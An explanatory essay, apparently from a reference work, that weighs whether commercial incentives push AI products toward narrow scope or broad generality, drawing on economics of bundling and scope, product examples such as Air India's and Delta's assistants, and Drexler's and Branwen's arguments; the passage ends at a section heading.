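# Do Market Incentives Push AI Products Toward Narrow Scope or Toward Generality?

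## What narrow and general mean for an AI product

An AI product is software that a company offers to customers and that relies on an AI model for much of its work. Many now run on general-purpose models, which learn from broad data and can do many unrelated tasks, such as translating a letter, fixing a program or summarising a lease. The company selling the product decides how much of this ability its customers may use. OpenAI lets people ask its public assistant, ChatGPT, about almost anything. An airline can use a model from the same company to offer travellers a help desk that deals only with flights, bags and refunds.

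Product scope is the range of topics, actions and users that a company intends a product to serve. A horizontal product has a wide scope and is sold to the public or across a whole company. A specialist product, which the trade calls "vertical AI", serves one industry or profession. People who follow the market disagree about which kind of product commercial pressure favours, and the answer matters for safety as well as business. If customers, insurers and courts already reward narrow products, whatever protection narrowness gives comes without new laws, but if they reward breadth, somebody has to pay for narrowness or require it.

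### The model and the product

An AI product can be broader or narrower than the model it is built on. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the rules the company sets for its models' behaviour, distinguishes the model, which the rules cover, from the system customers use, which also includes memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement. The blogger joiningdots, in *Artificial general-purpose intelligence*, calls such added layers a "harness" and points out that they can widen a product as well as narrow it. For example, a system can be good at arithmetic even if its model is poor at it, because the harness passes the sums to a calculator. A product may therefore cover fewer topics than its model could and still be able to do more than the model alone.

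Narrow products are often built on general models. Microsoft's *How Azure AI helped Air India reinvent customer service* (2026) describes AI.g, the airline's assistant, which runs on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Nobody programmed the assistant with dog breeds, but a passenger can ask about flying with a Labrador and get the pet policy because the model can already link Labradors to dogs and dogs to pets. Unlike Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, whose model can only play Go, AI.g is narrow mostly because of the layers around its model. Anyone who got past those layers could use the model's other abilities.

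A general-purpose AI product need not be generally intelligent. As joiningdots notes, economists judge a general-purpose technology such as electricity by how many uses people find for it, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that matches human cognition. The commercial argument about breadth relies only on the economists' meaning, as does European law, which regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems built on them.

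### Topics, actions and people

An AI product's scope has three dimensions: the topics it will discuss, the actions it can take and the people it serves. A product can be narrow in one and broad in another.

In less than a year, Delta Air Lines expanded what its app's assistant, Delta Concierge, could do and who could use it, while keeping its topics within air travel. The assistant deals with trips, bags and loyalty accounts. Delta's *Smarter journeys start here* describes the trial version's functions as limited "by design", so that staff could learn what customers needed and add to it. By summer 2026, according to Delta's *More control, fewer taps*, the assistant could rebook passengers during disruptions, cancel flights, submit refund requests and issue credits. It could still cancel only whole itineraries. Delta had also opened it to every member of its loyalty programme, which is free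 to join. Delta says it started small in order to learn, but it may also have feared errors, which press releases seldom mention.

A research tool for lawyers is nearly the opposite. It may have few users, but it covers a wide range of topics because legal disputes concern everything from patents to surgery.

### How companies restrict scope

A scope restriction is any measure that keeps a product inside its scope. Companies have six main kinds and often combine them.

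- System prompt: the product's maker gives the model standing instructions before the user's messages. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, imagine an airline that forbids talk of current weather so that customers do not take it as authoritative advice about delays.
- Input and output filters: separate software checks what goes into the model or what comes out. In an airline demonstration from OpenAI, a request for a poem about strawberries trips a relevance check, and the customer learns that the assistant answers only questions about airline travel.
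- Limited tools: the model acts on the world only through programs that the maker connects to it. A help desk without a payment tool cannot pay anybody.
- Fine-tuning: the maker trains an existing model further, on a smaller set of examples, to adapt it to a task.
- Contract terms: the model developer's usage policies bind the firm that builds the product, and that firm's terms bind the user. Delta (2025), for example, forbids customers to use its AI tools for fraud or to develop competing products.
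- Vetting of users: the seller admits only people of a certain age, membership or profession.

Because several parties can restrict the same product, companies that train AI models have written rules about whose instructions prevail. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks the company's own fixed rules first, then the instructions of the developer (the firm building the product), then those of the user. Askell and Carlsmith describe a similar ranking of Anthropic, "operators" and users, but say that whatever the operator wants, Claude should by default tell users what it cannot help with and point them to emergency services when a life is at risk. Even the narrowest help desk built on Claude should therefore do slightly more than its assigned task.

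OpenAI and Anthropic give their models different defaults for requests that a product's instructions don't mention. A request is off-topic if it falls outside the product's scope, whether or not it is harmful. OpenAI gives the example of a recipe app whose instructions mention only recipes and culinary advice. If a user asks for the latest sports news, the model should decline and offer cooking tips, because the request goes against the spirit of the instructions. Askell and Carlsmith write that where the instructions neither cover nor exclude a task, Claude should generally help, using its judgment about what the operator would want. For example, a help desk for a software product can answer a general coding question. The examples are not quite comparable, because coding is closer to software support than sports are to cooking. Still, a firm that writes one line of instructions may get a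 narrower product from OpenAI's model than from Claude.

Both companies describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match it. Testing is needed to show how well any of these restrictions hold against a user who tries to get around them.

### One line of models in three products

OpenAI's general-purpose models run in ChatGPT, in Air India's help desk and in Harvey, a research and drafting tool for lawyers.

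OpenAI both develops the model behind ChatGPT and makes the product, so it sets the restrictions itself. These mostly prohibit serious harm, such as help with building weapons, and add safeguards for users under 18. They don't limit ChatGPT to particular subjects. Anthropic's public assistant covers about as broad a range of subjects but is open to fewer people, because the company requires users to be over 18. Despite its breadth, the assistant also has standing instructions in a system prompt, which Anthropic publishes and which covers matters as small as where to send people who ask about the company's developer platform.

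Air India decides what its help desk, AI.g, is for. AI.g handles about 40,000 queries a day across more than 1,300 different questions, mostly routine ones about bookings and refunds. Microsoft reports a 97% success rate, but it counts any query that staff did not have to take over as a success, so the rate does not measure how often the answers were right. Air India is now testing agents that would carry out a refund from start to finish across several systems, so here too the range of actions is growing faster than the range of topics.

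The restrictions have become standard components. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI open sourced a new customer service agent framework*, OpenAI released the code of its airline demonstration for other firms to adapt. The code includes the relevance check and specialised sub-agents, one of which validates a confirmation number before it cancels a flight. Such checks can fail to run properly, and in a related OpenAI toolkit this raises an error only if the developer has switched on a strict mode. Airlines also differ in the range of topics they want covered. In an interview that OpenAI published, Virgin Atlantic described a concierge that should give customers inspiration for travel as well as manage their bookings.

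Harvey adds another company between the model and the user. Grupen (2026), in *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design*, explains that the product uses models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, partly because their strengths differ and partly to avoid depending on one provider. According to Anthropic's *Legal AI platform*, global law firms and Fortune 500 companies use Harvey for contract analysis, due diligence, compliance and litigation, and must request access. Harvey ties its answers to the firm's own documents and to legal sources. Its *Platform Agreement* (2026) binds customers to an acceptable use policy and to terms on security and data. Since Harvey can replace one general model with another, most of what makes the product a legal product comes from Harvey.

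### Generality and autonomy

Generality is different from autonomy, though people often use arguments about autonomy as if they were about generality. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) define generality as an agent's ability to operate effectively across different roles, contexts and tasks, and autonomy as its capacity to act without external direction or control. They grade four systems on each, using a scale from 0 to 5.

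| System | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 |

The grades are the two researchers' own judgments, and both language models are old, but the ordering still shows that a more autonomous system isn't necessarily more general. The car is the most autonomous of the four but less general than either language model, while the chatbot covers many subjects but needs a person's input at every turn. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that the same underlying model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and where a company deploys it.

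Narrowing a product's topics therefore does not by itself limit how long the product runs before anyone checks its work. The worry that AI agents will buy, send or delete things without asking applies to a refund agent as much as to a broad assistant, and a very general assistant can be checked often. OpenAI wants its models to agree with the user on a "scope of autonomy" before long tasks, covering which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop and ask. In the company's example, an assistant about to book a trip to London first confirms the dates, the hotel district and a budget of $4,000. This scope sets what the assistant may do within one task, whereas product scope is the range of tasks the product is for.

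### Who gains and who loses from breadth

Six parties have a stake in how broad an AI product is. The model developer trains the general-purpose model and sells access to it. It can sell one broad model to airlines, law firms and the public, but it can also be blamed for misuse in any of those settings. OpenAI lists protection from legal and reputational harm among the aims of its Model Spec. The application firm builds a product on a model, usually someone else's. A broader product may win it more customers and more work from each, but also gives it more ways to go wrong under its own name. Askell and Carlsmith write that firms that build on Claude take on responsibility for appropriate use within their platforms. A firm can try to pass some of this responsibility on, as Delta does by making customers solely responsible for verifying what its AI tools produce.

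A broad product gives the buyer one contract and one tool for many jobs, but the saving may be smaller than it looks. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, argue that a simple interface to a very general model moves complexity from the user to the organisation rather than removing it. The organisation then needs data pipelines, compliance checks and specialist staff. Their argument is conceptual, with the bank Morgan Stanley and the payments company Klarna as illustrations, and they do not measure these costs.

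Broad AI products give insurers more to cover, but insurers have to estimate what might go wrong, which is easier for a product that only handles refunds than for an assistant that answers anything. Courts have no commercial stake, but they decide who bears a loss. A broad stated purpose makes that harder because it leaves more room to argue over what the maker should have foreseen. Legislators want the economic gains that broad tools promise, but they also write many duties around a product's intended purpose, meaning the use its maker declares, and those rules are hard to apply to general-purpose products.

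### Three views of where the market leads

Some argue that the market rewards generality, because customers prefer a single product that does everything and developers earn the most by supplying it. Others argue that it rewards narrow products, because customers pay for dependable work on a defined job and want to avoid the costs and liabilities of breadth. A third view is that general models and narrow products grow together, because a good general model makes specialist products cheaper to build.

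OpenAI leans toward generality in one passage of its Model Spec. It gives developers wide latitude to restrict their products, trusting that those with overly restrictive rules "will be less competitive in an open market". The company offers no evidence for this, and the claim depends largely on the word "overly". Almost everyone would agree that too much restriction loses customers, but they disagree about how much is too much.

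The choice among the three views depends on several questions of fact. If general models match specialised ones on accuracy and price, the case for narrow services loses one of its main arguments, but the case for joint growth survives because a narrow product can be built on a general model. Companies' and consumers' purchases are evidence on all three views. Lawsuits and insurance favour narrowness only if they make a broad product more expensive to run than a narrow one on the same model. Joint growth also requires specialist firms to keep their customers once model developers start selling to the same industries. The restrictions on narrow products also have to work, because a help-desk assistant that users can persuade to do anything carries many of the liabilities of a general assistant while earning only help-desk income.

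## The case that the market rewards generality

The argument that profit favours breadth starts with costs. A company spends heavily to train a general-purpose model before anyone uses it, and can then recover the money from every use people find. Supporters add that customers prefer one product to ten, that sellers earn more from a bundle than from its parts, and that investors have funded work on general intelligence.

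### One training bill for many uses

Economies of scope are savings that a company makes by producing several things together instead of separately. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find them in the cost structure of foundation models, their term for general-purpose models. They distinguish three costs:

- Pre-training, the initial training on broad data, is a large one-off expense. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing alone behind Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023.
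- Adapting the model to an area of use, for example by fine-tuning it on a hospital's treatment records, is a much smaller expense that recurs with each new area.
- Running the model costs little per answer. In September 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) from its GPT-4o model, which was probably close to its own cost.

Korinek and Vipra expect "very large" economies of scope because the same model can edit a text, plan a holiday or find errors in code. In their earlier draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024), they say more directly that technology companies spend so much on pre-training because they can adapt the result to a wide range of tasks.

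A simple formula gives the number of tasks at which a general model becomes the cheaper choice. Suppose that pre-training costs F, that adapting the general model to one task costs a, and that building a separate narrow model for one task costs f. For n tasks, the general model costs F + an and the separate models cost fn. The general model is cheaper when

F + an < fn, which means n > F / (f − a).

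With F = 1,000, a = 2 and f = 12, the break-even is 1,000 / (12 − 2), or 100 tasks. These numbers are hypothetical.

| Tasks | One general model | Separate narrow models |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,100 | 600 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 200 | 1,400 | 2,400 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |

The break-even rises as the gap between f and a shrinks. If engineers learn to build narrow models for 4 instead of 12, it rises from 100 tasks to 500, and if a narrow model costs no more than an adaptation, the general model never breaks even. The break-even also rises with F. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for the leading models has roughly tripled each year. In the example, tripling F would raise the break-even to 300 tasks unless narrow models also became more expensive. A developer that wants to remain among the leaders therefore has to keep finding new uses for its models.

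The formula holds only if both kinds of model do the task equally well and cost the same to run. If the general model costs 5 more to run over the life of each task, it saves only 5 per task and the break-even doubles to 200. If it costs 10 more, it never breaks even.

Once a developer has paid F, it can't get the money back by staying out of a market, so it gains from any further use that brings in more than it costs to adapt and run the model. In the example, a rival that builds its own narrow model has to recover 12, while the developer has to recover only 2.

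Korinek and Vipra worry that costs like these will let only a few developers survive. They compare the market with that for digital platforms in the early 2000s, where many companies ran losses for years until one or a few survived and earned monopoly profits. Some of the same forces favor concentration in AI, including economies of scale and scope and users' reluctance to switch. Network effects are weaker, since people gain little when others join ChatGPT. They also argue that, unlike those platforms, a laboratory with the best internal model may be able to use it to build the next one faster.

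When they wrote, however, competition was fierce. Fourteen companies had surpassed the original GPT-4, and many observers thought prices barely covered running costs. Such competition could itself push developers towards broader products, although Korinek and Vipra do not draw that conclusion. A company that sells access to its model at running cost earns nothing towards F, so it has to recover F from products with higher margins.

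### Jobs that cross subjects

Anyone who buys a narrow product has to know beforehand what they will need it for, and often they don't. A person organising a conference may have to draw up a budget, read the venue contract, translate an invitation and repair the registration form on a website. They would have to find, learn and pay for four specialist products to do this, and a fifth if a speaker needed a visa.

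A single product that handles the whole job also avoids the need to move information between separate products. If every product must connect to every other, four products need six connections and ten need 45. Somebody has to build and maintain these connections, or the user has to copy the work across by hand.

Bakos and Brynjolfsson, in *Bundling Information Goods* (1999), cite research in which the effort of learning the commands accounted for a substantial part of the price of spreadsheet software. They treat such effort as a limit on how many goods a seller can usefully package together. A chat assistant loosens that limit because people use the same ordinary language to ask for a budget or a translation. Subscriptions also favor general products because, as Korinek and Vipra point out, people who pay a flat fee to one provider have little reason to pay another.

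OpenAI's Codex, which began as a tool for programmers, is a recent example of a product outgrowing its original scope. *OpenAI to roll Codex, ChatGPT and Atlas into desktop superapp within weeks* (Chang, 2026) reports that a growing number of non-developers used it and that OpenAI recast it as a platform for general office work. In June 2026 the company said it would merge Codex, ChatGPT and its Atlas browser into one desktop application. *OpenAI Declares Chat Dead in Shift to Super App* (PYMNTS, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting, describes the plan as the largest overhaul of ChatGPT since its launch. The growth in non-developer users is evidence of demand across subjects. The merger is weaker evidence, because a company that owns three products has reasons besides demand to combine them.

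The argument from demand is most convincing when the person who uses the product also chooses it. An airline, by contrast, buys a help desk for its passengers. It knows quite well what they will ask, and gains nothing if the help desk can also draw up a conference budget.

### Selling functions together

Bundling means selling several goods for one price. It can raise profits even if it doesn't lower production costs and no customer cares about having everything in one place. Bakos and Brynjolfsson trace the idea to the economist George Stigler, who showed in 1963 that bundling two goods can be profitable when the buyers who place the highest value on one good place the lowest value on the other.

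Suppose an AI company offers two functions, contract drafting and coding help, to a lawyer and a programmer. Serving an extra user costs the company nothing. The most each buyer would pay is as follows.

| Buyer | Drafting | Coding help | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | $18 | $6 | $24 |
| Programmer | $6 | $18 | $24 |

If the company sells the functions separately, it earns the most by charging $18 for each. The lawyer buys drafting, the programmer buys coding help, and the company takes in $36. At $6 each, both buyers would take both functions, but the company would take in only $24. If it sells the two functions together for $24, both buyers accept and it takes in $48. The bundle earns more because the lawyer and the programmer place the same value on the package, even though they value each function differently, so one price works for both.

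The gain disappears if the buyers have the same tastes. If both would pay $18 for drafting and $6 for coding help, the company takes $48 either way.

Bakos and Brynjolfsson extend the argument to bundles of hundreds or thousands of goods. Each customer values some goods highly and others hardly at all, but these differences tend to average out in a large bundle. The seller can therefore predict what people will pay for the bundle much better than what they will pay for any one good. For example, suppose customers' valuations of each good are spread evenly between $0 and $1, and are independent across goods. A seller with no running costs who prices each good separately will charge 50 cents, sell to half the customers and earn an average of 25 cents per good from each potential customer. In a very large bundle, nearly everyone values the contents at close to 50 cents per good, so the seller's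 earnings approach 50 cents per good, twice as much. A general assistant resembles such a bundle, with many functions that any one customer will rarely or never use.

Bakos and Brynjolfsson also prove that high costs per copy make bundling less profitable than separate sales. In the example of the lawyer and the programmer, separate sales earn more once each function costs the company more than $6 per buyer. At $8, the bundle earns $16 and separate sales earn $20. AI products fall between a web page and a physical good. A function that the customer ignores costs the seller nothing, but every answer takes computing power, and a lawyer whose bundle includes coding help may use a lot of it while valuing it little. The seller can limit use or charge heavy users more, but either makes the offer more complicated.

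A bundle can also contain things that some customers would pay to avoid. Bakos and Brynjolfsson mention pornography and advertisements, and an airline might likewise pay to avoid a help desk that discusses politics. When groups of customers have systematically different tastes, offering several bundles earns more than offering one bundle to everyone. An AI company that sold one package for lawyers and another for programmers would be close to selling specialist products.

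These results assume a single seller without rivals. In *Bundling and Competition on the Internet*, Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1998) consider competition and find that a company selling a bundle can drive an established single-product firm out of business when copies cost very little to make. Later writers describe a similar strategy, platform envelopment, in which a platform adds a neighbouring market's function to its own product.

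### General intelligence as a business plan

Several leading developers have said they want to build artificial general intelligence. Korinek and Vipra write that if one of them succeeded, the market for its models would be the entire economy. They put the market for generative AI in 2023 at about $3 billion, compared with a world economy of $100 trillion. On this reasoning, a developer that settled for a few profitable niches would give up nearly all of its potential future sales.

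Investors have backed this ambition heavily. When OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put the company's value at $852 billion. In *OpenAI Files IPO, Eyes Ad Tools Powered By General Intelligence* (2026), MediaPost expects the listing to increase the pressure on OpenAI to make money from its new advertising business while it works towards general intelligence. Advertising gives a company another reason to keep its product broad, because every subject people raise with an assistant is another chance to show them an ad.

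OpenAI's stated aim is weaker evidence about the market than the investment is. OpenAI adopted its mission in 2015 as a non-profit, years before it released ChatGPT, so it can't have been responding to its customers. Spreading AI widely also doesn't require broad products. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a post with the filing arguing that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI. Thousands of firms selling narrow products would meet that goal as well as one assistant in every home.

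The valuation is also ambiguous, because investors who are betting on a general model are not necessarily betting on a general product. Some may expect ChatGPT to take over most office work, while others may expect OpenAI to supply the models inside other companies' specialist products.

### Tools, agents and breadth

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an older essay by Gwern Branwen from the debate about AI safety, gives another reason to doubt that limited systems can last in a competitive market. It responds to the proposal that people could avoid the dangers of advanced AI by building only "Tool AIs", which provide information and leave all actions to humans, as a map application suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Branwen argues that "Agent AIs", which act for themselves, will win on both economic value and intelligence.

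The economic argument is partly about speed. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one step of a process helps only as far as the other steps allow. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make its decisions, better software can at most double the overall speed. The human may also eventually become the weaker partner. According to Branwen, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games of "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, from around 2007. People also mostly want results, and a driver who asks for directions, for example, would usually prefer just to arrive.

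Branwen considers the argument about intelligence more important. A system that can choose its own actions can choose which examples to learn from, how long to work on a hard problem and which outside sources to consult, and these choices also make it better at answering questions. AlphaGo reached a professional standard by learning to predict moves from records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

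Branwen also offers a short proof that an agent can do anything a tool can, and sometimes more, because it can always decline to act. The proof holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and enough time to benefit from its experiments. Branwen concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing to train, and that regulation and fear of rare disasters may delay them, but thinks the pressure to build them will always be there. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, applies the commercial argument to recent models, saying that developers are trying to make AI act on its own because it makes business sense and users want it.

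This argument is about autonomy, and much of it applies equally to narrow products. The trading program, the Go player and the military drone in Branwen's examples each act alone within a single field. A company that wants to remove the human supervisor can buy a narrow agent. Branwen's list of further reading includes a 2019 report by Eric Drexler, who expects narrow services to win commercially despite the benefits of agency.

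Two parts of the argument do apply to breadth, with conditions. The first is the bottleneck. If a worker spends 30% of a job moving material between specialist products, even products that work instantly can make the job only about 3.3 times as fast. A broad assistant that handles every step removes this delay, but so does good software for connecting the specialist products.

In principle, a broad product can do whatever a narrow one does by refusing everything outside a chosen scope. This proof assumes that the product can reliably recognise when to refuse, much as Branwen's agent has to learn when not to act. It also assumes that the spare abilities cost nothing to keep, but they may cost the maker a good deal if it has to test, secure and answer for them.

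### A broad model can sit inside narrow products

The main objection to the cost argument is that it concerns the model, while customers buy products. In the break-even formula, n is the number of tasks for which anyone uses the model. A hundred companies that each sell a product for a different task can therefore cover the training cost just as well as one company whose product handles them all.

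David Teece made a similar point about diversified firms in the early 1980s, according to Klein and Lien's *Diversification, Industry Structure, and Firm Strategy* (2009). He observed that economies of scope explain why it is cheaper to produce two things together, but not why a single firm should produce both. A firm with spare capacity can rent it out, so it should enter the second business itself only if contracts to share the capacity would be too costly to write or enforce. Klein and Lien add that when those costs are low, a diversified firm may do worse than a specialist because it has weaker incentives and more complexity to manage.

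General-purpose models are unusually easy to rent. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and bills each customer for the tokens it uses. Harvey and Air India both rent the models behind their products. Even Korinek and Vipra's example of economies of scope fits this pattern. They count more than a hundred thousand custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that other people adapt to particular purposes such as planning a trip. Most of the value in each may come from the general model, but the customer gets a narrower product.

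Supporters of breadth can answer that some contracts are harder to write. Klein and Lien distinguish sharing an input, such as a truck, from complementarity, where the value of work in one business depends on what happens in another. Contracts for complementary work are difficult because the parties can't list every contingency beforehand and a court may be unable to check what each of them did. The conference organiser has this problem on a small scale. The budget depends on the venue's contract, which depends on the number of guests, which depends on the website, and no one can specify in advance what the four specialist products will need from one another. A broad assistant can change the budget when the contract changes. Klein and Lien call the research on complementarity as a motive for diversification regrettably thin, so it is little help in judging how often such cases justify the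 extra cost of breadth.

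## The case that the market rewards narrow services

Supporters of narrow services doubt that jobs spanning several subjects often justify the extra cost of a broad product, because software can coordinate specialised parts to do them. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, made the fullest case for this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

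### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes AI progress as a growing collection of AI services. It argues against an idea then common among AI safety researchers, that progress would end in a single agent able to improve itself until it surpassed people at everything. In a summary of the same name, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defines a service as a system that produces bounded results for a task, using limited resources and time. Drexler's standard example is a translation system, which takes in text, returns text and stops. It may need to know a lot about history, chemistry and sport to translate well, but it applies that knowledge to one job.

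Developing AI consists of tasks such as interpreting a customer's request, proposing a design, testing the system and upgrading it. Drexler expects AI to take these over one by one. A customer with a new need could then order a new service, and the collection of services would be general because it could build any service it lacked.

With thousands of services, something has to match each request to the right one. Drexler suggests representing requests and services as long lists of numbers, arranged so that a request lies close to the services that suit it. The retailer Alibaba was already using this method to recommend products from among billions. If no service lies close enough, the request goes to a development service, which builds one. The first customer has to wait for the new service, but later customers can use it too. Drexler thinks good matching makes it less urgent to broaden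 any single model.

The commercial argument against a general agent has five steps:

1. Customers pay for what a system does, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft. They care about how well and how reliably it does this, and what it costs them.
2. No single service needs every ability. A system that drives cars doesn't have to prove theorems.
3. Meeting new demands requires a way to develop new services. It does not require one system that already has every skill.
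4. Any technology that allowed an agent to improve itself would first be useful to developers, who could use it to build services to order.
5. A general agent would need all the same functions inside it, including the equivalent of a research department. Packing them into one system removes none of the work and makes the parts harder to test.

A company that built such an agent would therefore take on a harder, riskier project and offer customers little they couldn't already buy.

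Drexler also expected narrow parts to produce better results. A driving system trained only on road data will get few examples of children chasing balls, though these are common on playgrounds. A separate component that has learned about people in many settings can supply that knowledge to the car and to other products. Shah compares specialised services to racing cars and buses, which each do their job better than a "generally capable vehicle" would.

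Shah nevertheless expects a unified agent to outperform the services at most tasks once someone can build one. In computer vision and language processing, researchers have repeatedly gotten better results by training one network on a whole task than by assembling separately designed parts.

Drexler was also arguing against autonomous agents that modify themselves, rather than general products as a whole, and ChatGPT is not such an agent. The first three steps of his argument apply to a general assistant, but the last two are much weaker against it. He also thought that people would likely build a general agent unless someone actively prevented it, because so many want to.

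### How finely tasks divide

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson traces the disagreement between Drexler and the critics to the size of tasks. A service is a large "lump" if it covers a wide set of tasks and splitting them up would be much less efficient.

A simple calculation gives the point at which splitting pays. Suppose a job has n steps, a specialist saves s on each step compared with a generalist, and each handoff between specialists costs h. Splitting the job pays if

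ns > (n − 1)h.

For example, an insurance claim might have five steps and four handoffs. If specialists save $2 a step and each handoff costs $1, splitting the claim among them saves $10 and costs $4. If each handoff costs $3, the handoffs cost $12 and the generalist is cheaper.

The critics whom Hanson quotes worry that handoffs will be inefficient. Peter McCluskey considers a project to cure cancer. Drexler would have people divide the project into smaller goals and check each one, which might delay a cure by hours or months compared with using a unified agent. McCluskey knows of no realistic case in which such a delay would be a strong reason to use the agent, but he finds this one close enough to be unsettling. Richard Ngo argues that many complex tasks don't divide easily, and that requiring every interface between the parts to make sense to people would put the services at a disadvantage.

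Hanson answers with the history of firms. Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry and these monopolists to merge into a few giants. Economists now generally expect a firm to do for itself what it has to coordinate closely or can't easily buy under contract. Smaller firms are otherwise more efficient, so most scholars don't expect even unregulated firms to become huge. Hanson thinks people who expect one unified AI are repeating Marx and Engels's mistake. He adds that beginners in software similarly overestimate how easy it is to build large systems without internal structure.

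The comparison is helpful but incomplete. Large firms suffer from weak incentives and from managers who can't keep track of everything, and it isn't clear that a large neural network has either problem. A market with few firms can also have many narrow services, since one company can run a thousand of them. Hanson lists several things that enlarge technology firms whether or not their work is hard to divide, such as taxes on trade between firms but not within them, and the fixed cost of complying with regulations. A market with a few giant AI companies would therefore be poor evidence that the work is hard to divide.

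### Testing, pricing and accountability

Narrow products also have practical advantages that don't depend on predictions about superintelligence. *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, a post on an effective altruism forum, points out that developers normally write tests for the tasks a program should do and run them all before each release. This is easier for a product that does a few tasks than for one that is supposed to do anything.

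A narrow product needs much less testing than a broad one. To be 95% confident that a product fails on fewer than 1% of cases of a given kind, its maker needs about 300 randomly chosen test cases without a failure, because a product that failed 1% of the time would have just under a 5% chance of passing them all. A product with five tasks therefore needs about 1,500 cases, and one with 1,000 tasks needs about 300,000. Testing costs the same per task, and the maker of the broad product has more tasks to recover the cost from. But the maker of the narrow product knows before release which five tasks to test, while nobody can list everything people will ask a general assistant to do.

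Updates add to the difference. If 1,000 tasks depend on one model, a change to it can affect any of them, so the maker has to repeat all 300,000 tests, compared with only 300 when each task has its own system and one system changes. Computers can rerun many tests cheaply, but in law or medicine an expert may have to judge the answers. A narrow product that runs on a rented general model gets less of this benefit, because its maker has to retest whenever the supplier changes the model. Customers can also type anything, so the maker has to test how the product handles off-topic requests, which can't all be listed.

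A clearly defined task also lets a company charge by result. If each attempt to process a refund costs the seller 20 cents and nine in ten succeed, each completed refund costs about 22 cents, and the seller can set a price above that. The seller of a general assistant can't calculate this cost without knowing what customers will ask. Even for a narrow product, the buyer and seller need to define the result carefully. Air India's measure, for example, counts every query that staff don't have to take over, so a supplier paid by that measure would profit from making staff hard to reach.

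Narrow services also make auditing and accountability easier. An auditor can compare a sample of refunds with the fare rules, and the airline can make its head of customer service answerable for them. When a whole company uses one assistant, the legal department can judge its contracts but not its code. Drexler's more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, proposes organising very capable AI systems the way institutions already organise large projects, by giving units specific tasks, budgets and limited authority, and by reviewing their work. A company could get much of the same benefit by limiting a general assistant department by department, but it would then be running several narrow products under one contract.

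None of this favors narrow services if customers mainly want the best product. The forum post concedes that software markets often have "superstar economics", in which the best search engine might earn 100 times as much as the second best. If a small improvement in quality wins most of the market, a company may be willing to pay for the additional testing.

### Small models and specialist investors

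Some researchers now argue for narrow models as well as narrow products. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose replacing ever-larger general models with "domain-specific superintelligence": small models that each surpass people in one field. They argue that a model trained only on medical documents can pick up the vocabulary without learning to reason about medicine, so they would first write down the field's structure, for instance in a knowledge graph, which records facts and the relations between them. A program can follow the graph's links to generate exercises with known answers, and developers can train a small model on these.

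A customer's request would go to an "orchestrator", a small general model that splits it among specialists. To evaluate a new drug, it might use one model for law and another for biochemistry, and the two would then reconcile their findings. Developers could replace either specialist without retraining the rest, and only the models needed for a request would use power. Some of the models could run on a phone.

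The economic case rests on running costs. Belova and colleagues argue that AI's main energy use has shifted from one-time training to the ongoing work of answering requests, and that models that reason at length use far more computing per request. High enough running costs would cancel the general model's advantage in the break-even example.

This is more a proposal than a demonstrated result. Some of its best examples come from fields with exact rules, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which solves Olympiad geometry problems by pairing a learned model with a program that makes strict deductions. Few questions in law or medicine have answers that a program can check so completely. Each field also needs its own knowledge graph, which raises the cost of every narrow model. The orchestrator can make mistakes too. If it divides 95% of requests correctly and each of three specialists is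 right 98% of the time, the whole system gets about 89% right, assuming errors are independent and go uncorrected. Only measurement can show whether the specialists are accurate and cheap enough to make up for these drawbacks.

*The Case for Specialized AI* (Chen and Burch, 2026) argues that general models will remain in use but are becoming a commodity. In January 2025, the ten leading models scored within five percentage points of one another on common tests. Access is also cheap. Chen and Burch cite GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model that costs 10 cents per million input tokens. When every firm can buy the same ability, they expect profits to go to firms that hold private data and build AI into the way an industry works. Chen and Burch write for the research arm of Contrary, an investment adviser whose clients may hold shares in the companies discussed, so Contrary may gain if readers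 come to favour specialist firms.

They also describe constrained decoding, which supports the argument from testing. The maker restricts the model to outputs that fit a set format. A refund service might have just three: approve, refuse, or refer to staff. A tester can cover three outputs much more easily than free text, although a correctly formatted decision can still be wrong.

Chen and Burch's evidence on profits is mixed. They compare AI with cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 63% of the infrastructure market but specialist firms such as Snowflake and Stripe built large businesses on top. That market was worth nearly $100 billion a quarter, however, so the three companies still took in around $60 billion. Chen and Burch also mention 73 companies that launched in the same week, all with tools for chatting with PDF files. These products were narrow but all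 alike, so a narrow scope alone evidently doesn't protect a firm from competition.

### What general-purpose models changed

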